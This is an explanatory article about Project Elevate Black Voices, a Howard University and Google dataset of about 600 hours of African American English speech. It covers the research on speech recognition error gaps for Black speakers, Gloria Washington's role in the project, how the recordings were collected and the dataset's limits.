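# Gloria Washington and Project Elevate Black Voices, the Howard–Google dataset of African American English speech

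## Why new recordings of African American English were wanted

Project Elevate Black Voices is a partnership between Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, to record African American English as people naturally speak it. The partners announced it on 20 September 2023, and Howard released the dataset, about 600 hours of speech, in June 2025. Gloria Washington, a computer scientist at Howard, is the university's principal investigator on the project. The recordings are meant to help developers build speech recognition software that makes fewer errors for Black users.

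### Speech recognition, African American English and word error rate

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns spoken words into text for voice assistants, dictation programs and automatic captions. Developers train it on large collections of recorded speech, and it tends to make more errors on kinds of speech that are rare in those collections. ASR systems traditionally paired an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a separate language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Many recent systems combine the two in one network.

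African American English (AAE) is a group of rule-governed varieties of English spoken in many Black American communities. It is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language. Not every Black American speaks it, and some people who are not Black do. *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) includes this point in its definition of AAE. AAE has its own patterns of sound and grammar. For example, speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) links this pattern to recognition errors.

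Habitual "be" is a much-studied feature of AAE grammar. "She be tired after school" means that she is usually tired then. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), Martin and Tang tested two ASR systems, DeepSpeech and Google Cloud Speech, on over 100 hours of spoken AAE. Both did worse on habitual "be" than on other uses of the word. Before the project began, Washington and a co-author summarized this experiment in *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a review of bias in speech recognition.

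The standard measure of ASR accuracy is word error rate (WER). Researchers compare the software's transcript with one made by a person and calculate

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words that the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words that the speaker actually said. Take the AAE sentence "he been had that car", with the stress on "been". If the software produces "he had that car", it has dropped one word of five, so S = 0, D = 1, I = 0 and N = 5, and the WER is 20%. But "been" was the word that meant "for a long time", and that meaning is gone from the transcript.

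### The 2020 study of five commercial systems

Much of the later research starts from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The study tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews by linguists, and those with white speakers came from a similar collection, Voices of California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from each collection by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. This gave them 19.8 hours of audio.

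The average word error rate (WER) across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). Error rates were highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women. If a transcript with a WER above 50% counts as unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' snippets were unusable, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

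Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. They ruled out vocabulary, since the systems could produce 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. The language models did not seem to be the cause either, although the researchers had to test public models such as GPT-2 in place of the companies' own. These models rated AAE grammar such as "he a pastor" as less likely than "he's a pastor", but overall they predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better than the white speakers'. The most telling test used 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. Google's WER on these phrases was 17% for Black speakers and 11% for white speakers, and Microsoft's was 13% and 7%.

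After comparing speech with the same wording, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models. They thought the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data, but this was an inference because they tested the products without inside access. That probable shortage is the basic argument for collecting new recordings.

### Did the recordings themselves cause the gap?

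Recordings of identical words can still differ in quality. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) raised this objection in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, after running Whisper, an ASR model from OpenAI, on a later and larger version of CORAAL. Whisper's WER was 56% on interviews from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, but 25 to 27% on those from two places in Georgia. Because the Princeville interviews were on tape, the researchers also tested Whisper on 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town, taken from a documentary film with professional sound. The WER on these was 29%.

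They call the problem "confounding by provenance". Dialect and sound quality both vary with the place of recording, so a high error rate in one place could come from either. Their evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge. The film and the tapes are different material, and people may speak differently to a film crew than to a linguist. The study also has no white speakers, so it cannot show how much of the racial gap would disappear with better equipment.

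The 2020 results by site allow a partial check. Dialect density in the table is the number of AAE features per word. A linguist counted these features in 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites.

| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 | Cassette tape, 2004 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 | Digital, 2016 |
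| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 | Digital, 2016 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | not counted | Digital, 2014 |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | not counted | Digital, 2017 |

Tape may well have inflated the error rate for Princeville, but it cannot explain the rate for Washington, which was far above that of either California site even though the interviews were digital. Rochester's interviews were also digital and show hardly any gap, but speakers there used the fewest AAE features. Tape therefore probably explains some of the 2020 gap, but not all of it. The samples are small, though, and Koenecke and colleagues warn against using them to draw conclusions about regional differences. They also acknowledge that comparing the eastern United States with California mixes the effects of region and race.

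Better evidence comes from speakers recorded with the same or nearly the same equipment. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, ran Whisper on 88 online mathematics lessons by 34 Black and white tutors, all recorded through one tutoring interface. Whisper was less accurate for the Black tutors. The tutors worked remotely, so their microphones and rooms may still have differed, but the comparison did not mix tape with digital recordings. The errors also affected a program that rated the tutors' teaching from transcripts. It rated the Black tutors' teaching talk higher than the white tutors' when it used human transcripts, but not when it used Whisper's.

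Both research teams also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of recordings. Ezema and colleagues reduced the gap but did not close it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on CORAAL and cut its average WER on that corpus from 34% to 27%, but its WER on the Princeville film rose from 29% to 82%. Existing AAE recordings could improve results on similar material without making the software reliable on AAE in general.

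### What the errors do to Black users

For *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a two-week diary of their experiences. The participants sent in short videos and answered questions when the technology failed. Twenty-three (77%) felt frustrated by errors, and 28 (93%) had changed the way they spoke so that a device would recognize their words. Six said the errors made them think of their race. Some blamed themselves for speaking badly or too fast.

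These percentages do not describe Black users as a whole. The researchers selected people who already had errors with voice technology and believed their way of speaking caused those errors, and they included no white comparison group. The diaries are better evidence of how people who notice the errors experience them.

Changing one's speech in this way is a form of code-switching, which here means shifting from AAE towards mainstream English so that a device or listener will understand. Cunningham and colleagues heard about the same habit in interviews with 19 AAE speakers and call it "invisible labor". Their interviewees also corrected transcripts by hand, typed instead of speaking, or asked a relative to talk to the device. Error rates don't measure this effort, and a person who code-switches successfully may even lower the WER.

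*Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities*, an article in Howard's student newspaper, The Hilltop, presents a 30-person diary study as part of the project team's work. This is almost certainly the 2021 study. Courtney Heldreth, the Google researcher who described it to the newspaper in 2023, co-authored the 2021 paper, and both accounts give the same number of participants and the same main finding, that Black speakers felt "othered" by voice technology. The one difference is that the newspaper gives the length as "several weeks". The diary study therefore came before the partnership and was one of the reasons for it.

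### Why Google could not rely on its own data

Google already had an enormous amount of speech from people using its products. In the launch announcement, *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*, Heldreth (2023) gives two reasons why this was not enough. Black users had learned to code-switch when talking to devices, so the product data rarely contained speech they had not altered to suit the machine. Security and privacy policies also limited what Google could do with the AAE it did have. The first problem reinforces itself because errors lead people to avoid AAE, which keeps AAE out of the data that could reduce the errors.

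Google researchers had tried to find AAE in existing recordings. For *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification*, Garg, Huo and colleagues (2023) trained a program called a classifier to separate AAE from other kinds of English. Its AAE examples were roughly 20 hours of CORAAL and 23 hours of YouTube audio. The team ran it on anonymized voice queries from southern regions where AAE is common and from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. This yielded about 8.4 million probable AAE utterances, or 1.8% of the untranscribed queries. The team transcribed these with a larger ASR model and used them to fine-tune a smaller one.

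On the main test set, WER for AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, a relative reduction of 7.7%, while WER for mainstream English stayed at 5.2%. (These rates are much lower than those of 2020 because the recordings are short voice queries, not interviews.) The team defined the disparity as the extra error on AAE relative to mainstream English:

disparity = (WER for AAE − WER for mainstream English) / WER for mainstream English

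The relative difference was 25% before fine-tuning, calculated as (6.5 − 5.2) / 5.2, and 15.4% afterwards. The relative reduction is given as 38.9% in the paper's introduction and 38.5% in its abstract.

The improvement was much smaller on a second test set, from the large metropolitan areas. There, WER for AAE fell from 6.6% to 6.4%, WER for mainstream English rose slightly, and the disparity fell only from 53.5% to 45.4%. A more basic problem is that the classifier also selected the test recordings, so any AAE it missed was absent from both the training data and the test. It found 94.7% of the AAE in a checked set of 100 utterances but only 30.6% in the full set of short queries. Garg and colleagues call for tests on speech that the classifier did not select. No classifier, however, can find natural AAE in queries where the speaker had already code-switched.

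### The size of the problem in recent studies

Scott, Liang and colleagues published *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* in October 2025, but they ran the tests in 2022. They compared African American and white speakers from the Pacific Northwest under the same recording conditions, which addresses both the regional problem in the 2020 study and the objection about equipment. The mean word error rate across four commercial systems was 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. The gap was 10 percentage points for Apple (24% and 14%) and Google (26% and 16%), 2 points for Amazon, and zero for IBM.

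This control meant using a very small sample, with four speakers from each group reading word lists in the frame "write ___ today". People use more dialect features in conversation, so the method may understate the gap in everyday use. A larger difference appears in medical conversations. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) examined patients talking with nurses during home visits. Amazon's general transcription service had a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the 2026 review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*.

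There is some evidence that larger models might solve the problem without special recordings. Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* that Google's Universal Speech Model, trained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio, reached a WER of 11.2% on CORAAL. That is far below the rates of 2020, though there is no figure for comparable white speakers. The four other models they tested all did worse on AAE than on mainstream English. The best had a WER of 28.1% on AAE and 21.3% on mainstream English, but the mainstream recordings were made in a sound-insulated booth, so sound quality may again explain part of the difference.

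*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the gap between standard and minority accents closes automatically as new systems are released. The researchers tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, and the gap narrowed significantly over time on only two of the sets. They did not test AAE, and most of the minority accents they tested belong to people who learned English as a second language, so the result bears on AAE only indirectly.

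In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) provide newer data on users' experience from a survey of 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States, conducted between July 2023 and August 2025. The researchers found the 86 Atlanta respondents, most of whom were Black, through community centers and a conference of Black engineers. When a device failed to recognize their speech, 87% of the Atlanta group repeated themselves, 58% changed the way they spoke, and 48% stopped using the technology. The sample was not random, and the survey did not measure how often errors occur. Asked whether they would give voice samples to improve the software, 62% of the Atlanta respondents said yes, the lowest share of the four places, and 31% said maybe.

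## Who runs the project, and what Gloria Washington wants from it

### How the partnership began

Accounts differ on who started the project. The Hilltop credited Courtney Heldreth of Google in October 2023, a month after the launch. It reported that Heldreth wanted to understand why Black people struggled to use speech technology in their natural voices, sought out Howard as a partner, and invited Washington and other academics to take part. Washingtonian, a local magazine, reported in August 2025 that Heldreth and Washington had come up with the idea together.

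Naomi Jeffries and Taylor Swinton interviewed Washington that same month for The Hilltop's *Howard And Google Partner To Improve Speech Recognition for Black Users*. They date the initiative's start to "almost five years ago", or about late 2020, and credit Heldreth with first identifying the problem. In the launch announcement, Heldreth recalls that early conversations with Washington showed they were working on similar questions, such as why AAE speakers have to code-switch with voice technology. Heldreth therefore probably approached Washington first, and the two then planned the project together. The 2020 date may refer to those conversations, since the team began collecting data only in the summer of 2023.

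### Why Google went to a university

Companies had previously collected speech from underrepresented groups through third-party vendors. Heldreth objects that these vendors did not always know the culture well. This is a particular problem with AAE because people may not use it in front of strangers. David Green, a Howard English professor on the project team, says in the announcement that AAE belongs to a community and that people do not always want to share it. A vendor could recruit AAE speakers and still record mostly code-switched speech, the same defect Google had found in its product data.

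Trust was another reason. In The Root's *Google and Howard University Are Changing The Future Of Voice Technology*, published on the day of the launch, Heldreth says Black Americans' distrust of technology is justified, given the history of data collection. She also points out that voice recordings are biometric data, which can identify a person. Darryl Wright, a product manager at Google, told The Root that the relationship with Howard had to exist before the partners could agree on their goals.

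Google gave up some control in return. Howard owns the recordings, so Google needs a license to use data it paid to collect, and Howard decides who else gets access. A company that hires a vendor can usually buy the recordings outright and has fewer people to consult. Howard gained a valuable research collection, but it took on much of the administration, and its reputation could suffer if someone misuses the voices.

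Lucretia Williams, the project lead at Howard, argues in a book chapter quoted in Howard University's *A Tool for All* that letting powerful institutions hold Black people's data "historically has never ended well". But she expects new technology to exclude Black people if developers have no data from them. She supports collecting the data, though she says she constantly asks herself whether the team is going about it the right way.

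Howard still works with outside companies on transcription, so the choice did not remove vendors from the project. Heldreth's argument is plausible, but it rests on the partners' own experience, and there is no direct test of whether a university collects better recordings than a vendor.

### The division of work

Under the arrangement announced in 2023, Google pays for the project, supplies the infrastructure for collecting data, and does user experience research to gather the community's views. Howard recruits participants, manages the vendors, coordinates the work with other HBCUs and maintains the repository. Neither the 2023 announcement nor Howard's 2025 release statement includes the amount of Google's funding.

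Google provides funding and, according to Heldreth, also studies the risks of collecting speech. She says its AI Principles "directly inspired" Howard's best practices. In an October 2023 NPR interview, *With new research, your smart speaker might better understand African American English*, Washington put more emphasis on Howard's role, saying that her team had created guidelines and that Google had agreed to follow them. These accounts are compatible, but it is unclear from them how much each partner contributed to the guidelines.

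The Hilltop reported in 2023 that the team had 13 members. The table lists the main people named in public accounts. It gives Green's post as of 2023 and the others' posts as described between 2023 and 2025.

| Person | Post | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Gloria Washington | Associate professor of computer science, Howard | Principal investigator, later co-principal investigator |
| Courtney Heldreth | Leader of a user experience team for responsible AI, Google Research | Co-principal investigator at Google |
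| Darryl Wright | Product manager, Google | Work on representative data and community trust |
| David Green | Director of first-year writing, Howard | Identifying and categorizing features of AAE |
| Lucretia Williams | Senior research scientist, Howard | Project lead, including community events |
| Jazette Johnson | Former senior research scientist, Howard | Member of the core research team in the first year |

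Green is a scholar of rhetoric, including African American and hip-hop rhetoric. He helps the team decide which features of the recorded speech the technology needs to recognize. In Howard University's podcast episode *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 2* (2024), he explains that these features go beyond pronunciation. Speech differs between Washington, Maryland and Baltimore, and so do references to foods, restaurants and customs. He also wants the software to allow for sounds that people make before or after a sentence, or while they think. Software could correctly transcribe every word of "I quit school because of recess", an example he gave The Hilltop in 2023, without identifying its meaning, "I don't play games".

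### Washington's title and Williams's role

Washington was the project's principal investigator at its launch in September 2023, and Howard still used that title in its podcast a year later. Howard's June 2025 release statement listed Washington and Heldreth as co-principal investigators and Williams as project lead. The Hilltop also called Washington a "co-principal investigator" that August. There is no public explanation for the change, which may recognize that each partner had its own lead researcher. It does not show that Washington had stepped back.

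Accounts differ on who led the project. Washingtonian's article focuses on Williams. It reports that she had spent much of the previous two years leading the effort, and it credits her and her team with recruiting the participants. In *AI and HU*, a fall 2025 article in Howard's magazine, Flannery credits Washington, Williams and other researchers from Howard and Google. Howard University's *Howard’s Human-Centered AI Institute Bridges Disciplines to Make AI Work for Humans* names only Washington as leader, and is mainly a profile of the institute she directs.

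The titles help reconcile these accounts. A principal investigator is formally responsible for a funded project, while a project lead usually manages the work. Williams says in the release statement that she wanted to "carefully curate" the community events so that people could ask uncomfortable questions about privacy. She also presented the work at a Howard research symposium in April 2025. She probably provided much of the daily leadership, at least for recruitment and events, though no published account describes exactly how she and Washington shared the work. Johnson, whom Howard University's Human-Centered AI Institute calls an integral member of the team in its first year, also deserves credit for the early period.

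The project is part of Washington's work as director of Howard University's Human-Centered AI Institute. The institute says it was founded in August 2022 and that its first sponsor was the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. Its researchers are developing chatbots and augmented reality displays to help naval officers make decisions under stress. Williams also works on this, comparing how students use the software in a calm simulated setting and in a noisy one with little time. Google, not the navy, sponsored the speech project, but the institute presents the dataset as its researchers' work. Both projects fit Washington's idea of human-centered AI, in which researchers study a system's effects on its users as well as its performance.

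### How voice errors affect people

Washington says in the launch announcement that constantly adjusting their speech leaves Black users feeling left out, or "othered". On NPR she said the errors create a kind of impostor syndrome, a feeling of not belonging, because the technology works for Black users only some of the time. The 2021 diary study gives some support to both remarks, but it did not measure impostor syndrome, so that claim is Washington's interpretation.

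Washington's interest in the subject grew out of research on microaggressions, brief and often subtle slights against members of a marginalized group. She told The Root she had been fascinated by how often Black women experience them, and by how people's ways of communicating affect their working lives. She wanted to use technology to reduce this bias. At Howard she runs the Affective Biometrics Lab, which studies technology that uses people's physical or behavioral traits to identify them or recognize their emotions. The lab's listed projects include training AI to classify microaggressions in text, in the hope of improving diversity training. Its Slang Project is closer to the Google partnership because it examines how well voice technology interprets slang used by Black people.

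Washington gives a standard technical explanation for the errors. In Howard University's *The GenAI Revolution, Ep 1* (2024), she says that AI becomes biased when developers train and test it on data that is too similar. She compares this to an image model that was trained only on images of short, light-skinned Black children and then fails to recognize a tall, dark-skinned 13-year-old. Her point about testing also applies to Google's classifier study, which tested only on speech that the classifier had selected.

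Washington is also concerned about safety while driving. She comes from Missouri, and she told The Hilltop that her dialect comes out when she is driving, listening to music and trying to find her way. She wants to be able to say, "Yo, can you find me some food?" instead of composing a formal question. In the 2024 podcast, she argued that car voice assistants, including the one in her BMW, do not understand Black people and that the resulting distraction could cause a crash. The risk is plausible, but she offers no accident data, and the 2020 tests of commercial systems did not cover driving.

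### An assistant that speaks African American English

Better transcription alone would not achieve everything Washington wants. In Howard University's podcast, Sabrina Bramwell, a graduate student who worked on the project, asks Apple's assistant Siri to get her to "the crib", meaning home. Siri offers directions to a place called "soul food crib". It evidently recognized the word but misinterpreted it, so the word error rate for that request might well have been zero. Recordings and transcripts can help developers find such expressions, but the software that interprets requests also has to change.

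Washington's longer-term goal is an assistant that can code-switch and speak AAE to people who want it to. On NPR, she described it as a version of Siri or Alexa that would let people be comfortable being themselves. Such an assistant would also need to generate AAE sentences and pronounce them convincingly, so a dataset made for speech recognition is at most a first step.

An assistant that speaks AAE risks caricature. Williams's book chapter discusses a related case, the animated "AI rapper" FN Meka, which Capitol Records briefly signed in 2022 and which critics widely condemned for its stereotypes of Black people. Washington, by contrast, wants Howard and other HBCUs to create the technology, and hopes her own students will build some of it. That would give Black developers more control over how an assistant sounds, but it would not settle which of the many varieties of AAE the assistant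 should speak, or whether users would want a machine to speak AAE at all.

### Who should shape AI

Washington came to Howard around 2015 after working in industry, where she had noticed how few Black computer scientists there were. She wants students to become "a technology producer rather than just a technology consumer", as she says in the 2024 podcast. Chase Howard, a Howard freshman, raised a similar concern about the project in The Hilltop, asking what students would get out of the partnership and how the university would help them get internships and a place where decisions are made.

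Washington wants people outside computer science to help shape AI. In WorkingNation's *CES 2024*, an interview at the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, she says that discussions of AI ethics should include community advocates, parents, older people, and people who have been in prison. They may notice harms that specialists have never considered. She also supports laws and policies on privacy and bias. In her courses, she asks students to consider how their projects could further marginalize someone.

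She expects this approach to benefit people beyond Black American communities. She says voice assistants also fail many people who learned English as a second language, and that the team's experience of collecting different dialects could help both them and speakers of African dialects. The recordings themselves are of AAE, though, so a system trained on them might not improve for other accents.

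Washington is also concerned about AI's physical infrastructure. Speaking to The Hilltop in 2025, she pointed to Memphis, Tennessee, where data centers have raised environmental concerns. The newspaper cites a Guardian report that Elon Musk built an AI supercomputer there, powered by 35 methane gas turbines, without legal permission. Washington said that Project Elevate Black Voices has no ties to AI data centers and that Howard stores the dataset on campus servers.

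Her assurance covers where the recordings are kept, but not the computing companies do with them. Google already uses the dataset and, as Flannery notes, depends on large numbers of data centers. The project probably accounts for a tiny share of that demand, since Google trained its Universal Speech Model on about 20,000 times as much audio.

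## How the speech was gathered and what the dataset contains

### Community events

The team recruited participants at community events and had them record their speech by phone. It held eight events across the country, according to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence’s Bias*, an article about her April 2025 talk. Howard's release statement says that Black panelists who lived and worked in the area led open discussions of Black culture, technology and the growth of AI, and that the team ended by introducing a three-week recording study and inviting people to sign up.

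The events were a way to recruit people, but Williams also wanted to hear their concerns before recording anyone. She told Flannery that the team did not want people to feel that researchers were "just taking our data".

An event in Irvine, California, probably followed this pattern. The listing *Celebration of Black Voices (SoCal)* on BlackNLA, a Los Angeles website, advertised a two-hour gathering on Friday, 22 September 2023, at an entrepreneurship center of the University of California, Irvine. The program included artists, speakers on Black culture, and an introduction to AAE and speech recognition. Visitors could also join a paid three-week study with daily surveys in a mobile app.

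Neither Howard nor Google appears in the listing, but the link to the project is a strong inference because the subject, daily phone surveys, three-week length and payment all match. The event took place two days after the partners announced the project, and The Hilltop later reported that the team had collected voices from California to the Deep South.

People could also join without attending an event. In October 2023, The Hilltop published a link to an online sign-up form, and Washington told the newspaper that the team was visiting other HBCUs, such as Spelman and Morehouse in Atlanta, to interest people in the study. The team later worked with Black churches. These routes probably explain much of the dataset's geographic spread, since the speakers represent 32 states and the eight events could have been held in at most eight.

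There is no complete public list of the events. The table shows the places that public accounts connect with the collection.

| Place | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Washington, DC, area | Washington described an event there in October 2023 |
| Irvine, California | Listing for September 2023, probably for this project |
| Atlanta | Planned in October 2023, visited by September 2024 |
| Baltimore | Visited by September 2024 |
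| Houston | Still planned in September 2024 |
| Alabama | Still planned in September 2024 |
| New Orleans | Planned in September 2024, named as a source of voices in June 2025 |
| Chicago | Named as a source of voices in June 2025 |

The eight places in the table may not be the sites of the eight events. Some planned trips may not have happened, and a speaker from Chicago could have signed up online or while studying elsewhere.

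### Ten spoken answers a day

Participants received ten questions a day for three weeks and recorded spoken answers. They could reply quickly at different times of day, and the team encouraged them to be casual and honest. Washington gave The Hilltop two examples: "How would you refer to this bowl of shrimp and grits?" and "Fill in the blank – I wish a person ____." Washingtonian reported another, "What are your hobbies?" In Howard University's 2024 podcast, Green said participants also talked for "a minute or so" about their favorite home cooking, and described family customs, how they carry out certain tasks and how they ask for things.

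The questions were informal because people tend to speak more carefully when they know someone is studying their speech, a difficulty linguists call the observer's paradox. A familiar subject can shift a speaker's attention from pronunciation and grammar to what they want to say. The team therefore focused many questions on the Black community and, according to Howard University, included references to Black culture and ways of speaking. Green says in Heldreth's announcement that the team helped participants draw on their own experiences and looked for ways to bring out regional dialects.

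Different prompts are likely to produce different features of AAE. The picture of shrimp and grits may lead people to use a local name for the dish, and the unfinished sentence may lead them to use a familiar expression. Questions about family customs concern what people usually do, which habitual "be" expresses, so a speaker might say "my auntie be cooking on Sundays". Having people read sentences aloud could capture only differences in pronunciation, because the grammar would be fixed in advance.

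### Payment

Participants received up to $599. Williams told Washingtonian that researchers who study vulnerable communities often gain more than the people they study, and payment was one way to correct this. Howard University calls such payment "extremely rare in an era of unchecked data access". That is reasonable when the comparison is with companies that collect material from the internet, but researchers commonly pay study participants.

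The maximum payment is about $2.85 for each of the 210 questions, or about $317,000 in total for 530 people. The unusual amount may reflect US tax rules, which at the time generally required organizations to report such payments once they reached $600 in a year. It is unclear what participants had to do to earn the full sum. If they were paid per answer, they would have had a financial reason to answer every question but not to talk at length, which could have affected the recordings.

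### Transcription

A Black-owned company transcribed all the recordings, according to Washingtonian. Heldreth announced in 2023 that the Howard team would work closely with transcription vendors and AAE experts such as Green. Green said that guides to the "nuances and differences of Black speech" would be important.

Transcripts need this care because speech recognition software learns from them. If a transcriber changes "he been had that car" to "he had that car", the software learns to leave out "been". Chang and colleagues note that the transcripts in CORAAL keep such grammar.

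Pronunciation is harder to deal with. A speaker who drops the last consonant of a cluster may pronounce "walked" like "walk". The transcriber can write "she walked home yesterday", which gives the intended word, or "she walk home yesterday", which is closer to the sound. If the software produces "walk", it has made one error in four words under the first rule, a WER of 25%, and no errors under the second. Williams has noticed a similar problem in her own press interviews, where transcription software sometimes drops the "-ed" from her words.

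Transcribers also need a rule for sounds that are not words. Green gives the example of a "chirp" or "teaser", which he connects with African languages and with Black speech elsewhere in the world. The sound has no obvious spelling, so a transcript could easily leave it out. The release statement and press accounts do not include the project's rules on these points, and developers would need them to interpret any error rate they measured on the dataset.

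### Reporting back

After completing the dataset, the team sent participants a newsletter about the project and wrote a case study for other researchers, *Centering Black Voices* (2025), by Johnson, Williams, Nias, Aryal and Washington. Johnson presented it in Yokohama, Japan, at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers, according to Howard University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The paper offers "lessons learned and reflections", in the words of its subtitle, from a large AAE collection at a historically Black university, so it is the team's own account of its work, not an independent evaluation. The institute also says the project "always tends to stir up the room" but does not explain what people argue about.

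### The size of the dataset

The project had about 200 participants in October 2023, and the team expected its first round of research to end that December. The final number was more than 530, according to Washingtonian.

It is unclear why the reported total stayed at 600 hours. Washington gave that figure in Howard University's September 2024 podcast, when she still planned to visit Houston, Alabama and New Orleans. Howard repeated it in April and June 2025. The later trips may have added little, or the team may have removed unusable recordings as new ones came in. The 2024 figure may also have been a target that Washington expected to reach.

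Neither partner has published averages, but the totals allow some rough calculations. They assume exactly 530 speakers and 600 hours.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech per person | 600 × 60 ÷ 530 | About 68 minutes |
| Largest possible number of answers | 530 × 10 × 21 | 111,300 |
| Average answer, if everyone answered everything | 600 × 3,600 ÷ 111,300 | About 19 seconds |
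| Speakers per state | 530 ÷ 32 | About 17 |

The true average is probably longer than nineteen seconds because some people will have skipped questions or dropped out. If every answer had lasted a minute, as Green's description of the cooking question suggests, the dataset would contain 36,000 answers, or about 68 per person, a third of the questions asked. The average is likely between nineteen seconds and a minute, since filling in a blank takes a few seconds and describing a recipe takes much longer.

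Washington radio station WTOP's *Speech recognition programs don’t get everything right, especially if you’re Black* (2025) points out that 600 hours is not much by AI standards. This is true for training a large model from scratch, but developers can adapt a model already trained on other speech with much less data. Chang and colleagues, for example, used 100 hours of mostly mainstream English to train recognizers on top of existing speech models. The Howard dataset is also about 14 times as large as the 43 hours of AAE that Google used to train its dialect classifier.

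*AfriSpeech-200* (2023), a collection of English spoken with African accents, has 2,463 speakers but only about 200 hours of audio, or roughly five minutes per person. Howard recorded far fewer people but about 14 times as much speech from each. Uncommon grammatical features are more likely to appear in an hour of speech than in five minutes, and the longer recording also shows how one person's speech varies from topic to topic. For covering many dialects, though, adding a new speaker usually helps more than recording another hour from someone already in the collection.

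### How well it covers regional dialects

The number of speakers in any one state could be far from the average of 17. In *AfriSpeech-200*, for example, speakers come from 13 countries, an average of about 189 per country, but 1,979 of them are in Nigeria. Ten of the countries have fewer than 40 speakers each, and three of those have only one.

The Howard dataset may be uneven in the same way, since the team recruited in particular cities and at particular universities. If half of its speakers came from five states, the other 27 states would have about ten each. Even a group of 17 speakers is small, with fewer than three people per category if it is divided equally between men and women and among three age groups.

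States are also a crude measure of dialect. Green hears differences between Washington, Maryland and Baltimore, all within a small area, and a dataset that labeled speakers only by state would group Baltimore with Washington's Maryland suburbs. In Howard University's podcast, Gloria Washington says that speech in Louisiana "totally changes" between New Orleans and the north of the state. Software may also misspell local names, such as a restaurant's, that were missing from its training data.

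In the 2020 study, Black speakers' use of AAE varied widely from place to place, so developers can't tell how much AAE speakers use from the number recorded in each place. The project recruited African Americans who answered in their own way, so some of its 600 hours may contain few AAE features. A count of AAE features per word for each speaker would help developers choose recordings and test whether errors increase as people use more AAE.

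The team had aimed for a national mix of ages, genders and regional dialects. The release statement gives the number of states but not the number of speakers in each, and it has no breakdown by age or gender. Error rates in the 2020 study were highest for Black men, so a dataset with too few men could leave out many of the speakers the software serves worst.

"We didn't get everything," Washington told The Hilltop in 2025 about the speech collection. The team is setting up a Consortium for African American English Dialect to gather more speech, including in states with smaller Black populations, such as Arizona. Williams also hopes to add other dialects of the African diaspora spoken in the United States, according to Washingtonian. In 2024, Green described Caribbean American and diasporic speech as part of his work, so the first version may contain some of it, but apparently not enough for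 the team to consider it covered.

### Who volunteered

Participants chose to take part and probably differ from people who did not. An evening event about Black voices in technology attracts people with an interest in the subject and time to attend. Recruiting through universities is likely to bring in younger and better-educated speakers, though Black churches may have helped the team reach older people. Participants also needed a suitable phone and the patience to answer 210 questions.

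Trust also affects who contributes speech. Some of the Atlanta respondents in Liang and Wassink's survey were unsure about giving voice samples or unwilling to give them. Local panelists and open discussion may have persuaded some people who would have refused a company's request. But those who most distrust technology companies are still likely to be missing from the dataset, and their speech may differ from that of the volunteers.

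This is a smaller problem for training software than for measuring its accuracy. Training needs a wide variety of speakers, which volunteers can provide even if the proportions are wrong. Estimating an error rate for Black Americans as a whole would require a sample that resembles that population. Researchers also cannot measure a racial gap in accuracy with this dataset alone, because the project recruited only African Americans. They would need recordings of white speakers answering similar questions on similar phones.

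### Short answers and natural speech

Most of the recordings are probably short replies from one person. Such recordings suit voice assistants and dictation, where people usually speak alone and briefly. They are less suitable for captioning meetings or transcribing medical visits, where speakers interrupt and respond to one another and change their style as the conversation develops. CORAAL's interviews, with more than 150 speakers, are a better source of extended talk, even though a linguist is present.

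A model trained only on phone answers might get better at recognizing them but still fail in conversation, much as Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Whisper improved on interviews but not on film. Developers could reduce this risk by combining the Howard recordings with interviews and other kinds of speech.

The project's central aim was to record speech that people had not adjusted to make themselves understood, and its design has a clear advantage over Google's product data for this purpose. A participant who describes a favorite meal is only making a recording, so there is no failed request to correct. Three weeks of daily questions also give people time to get used to the process.

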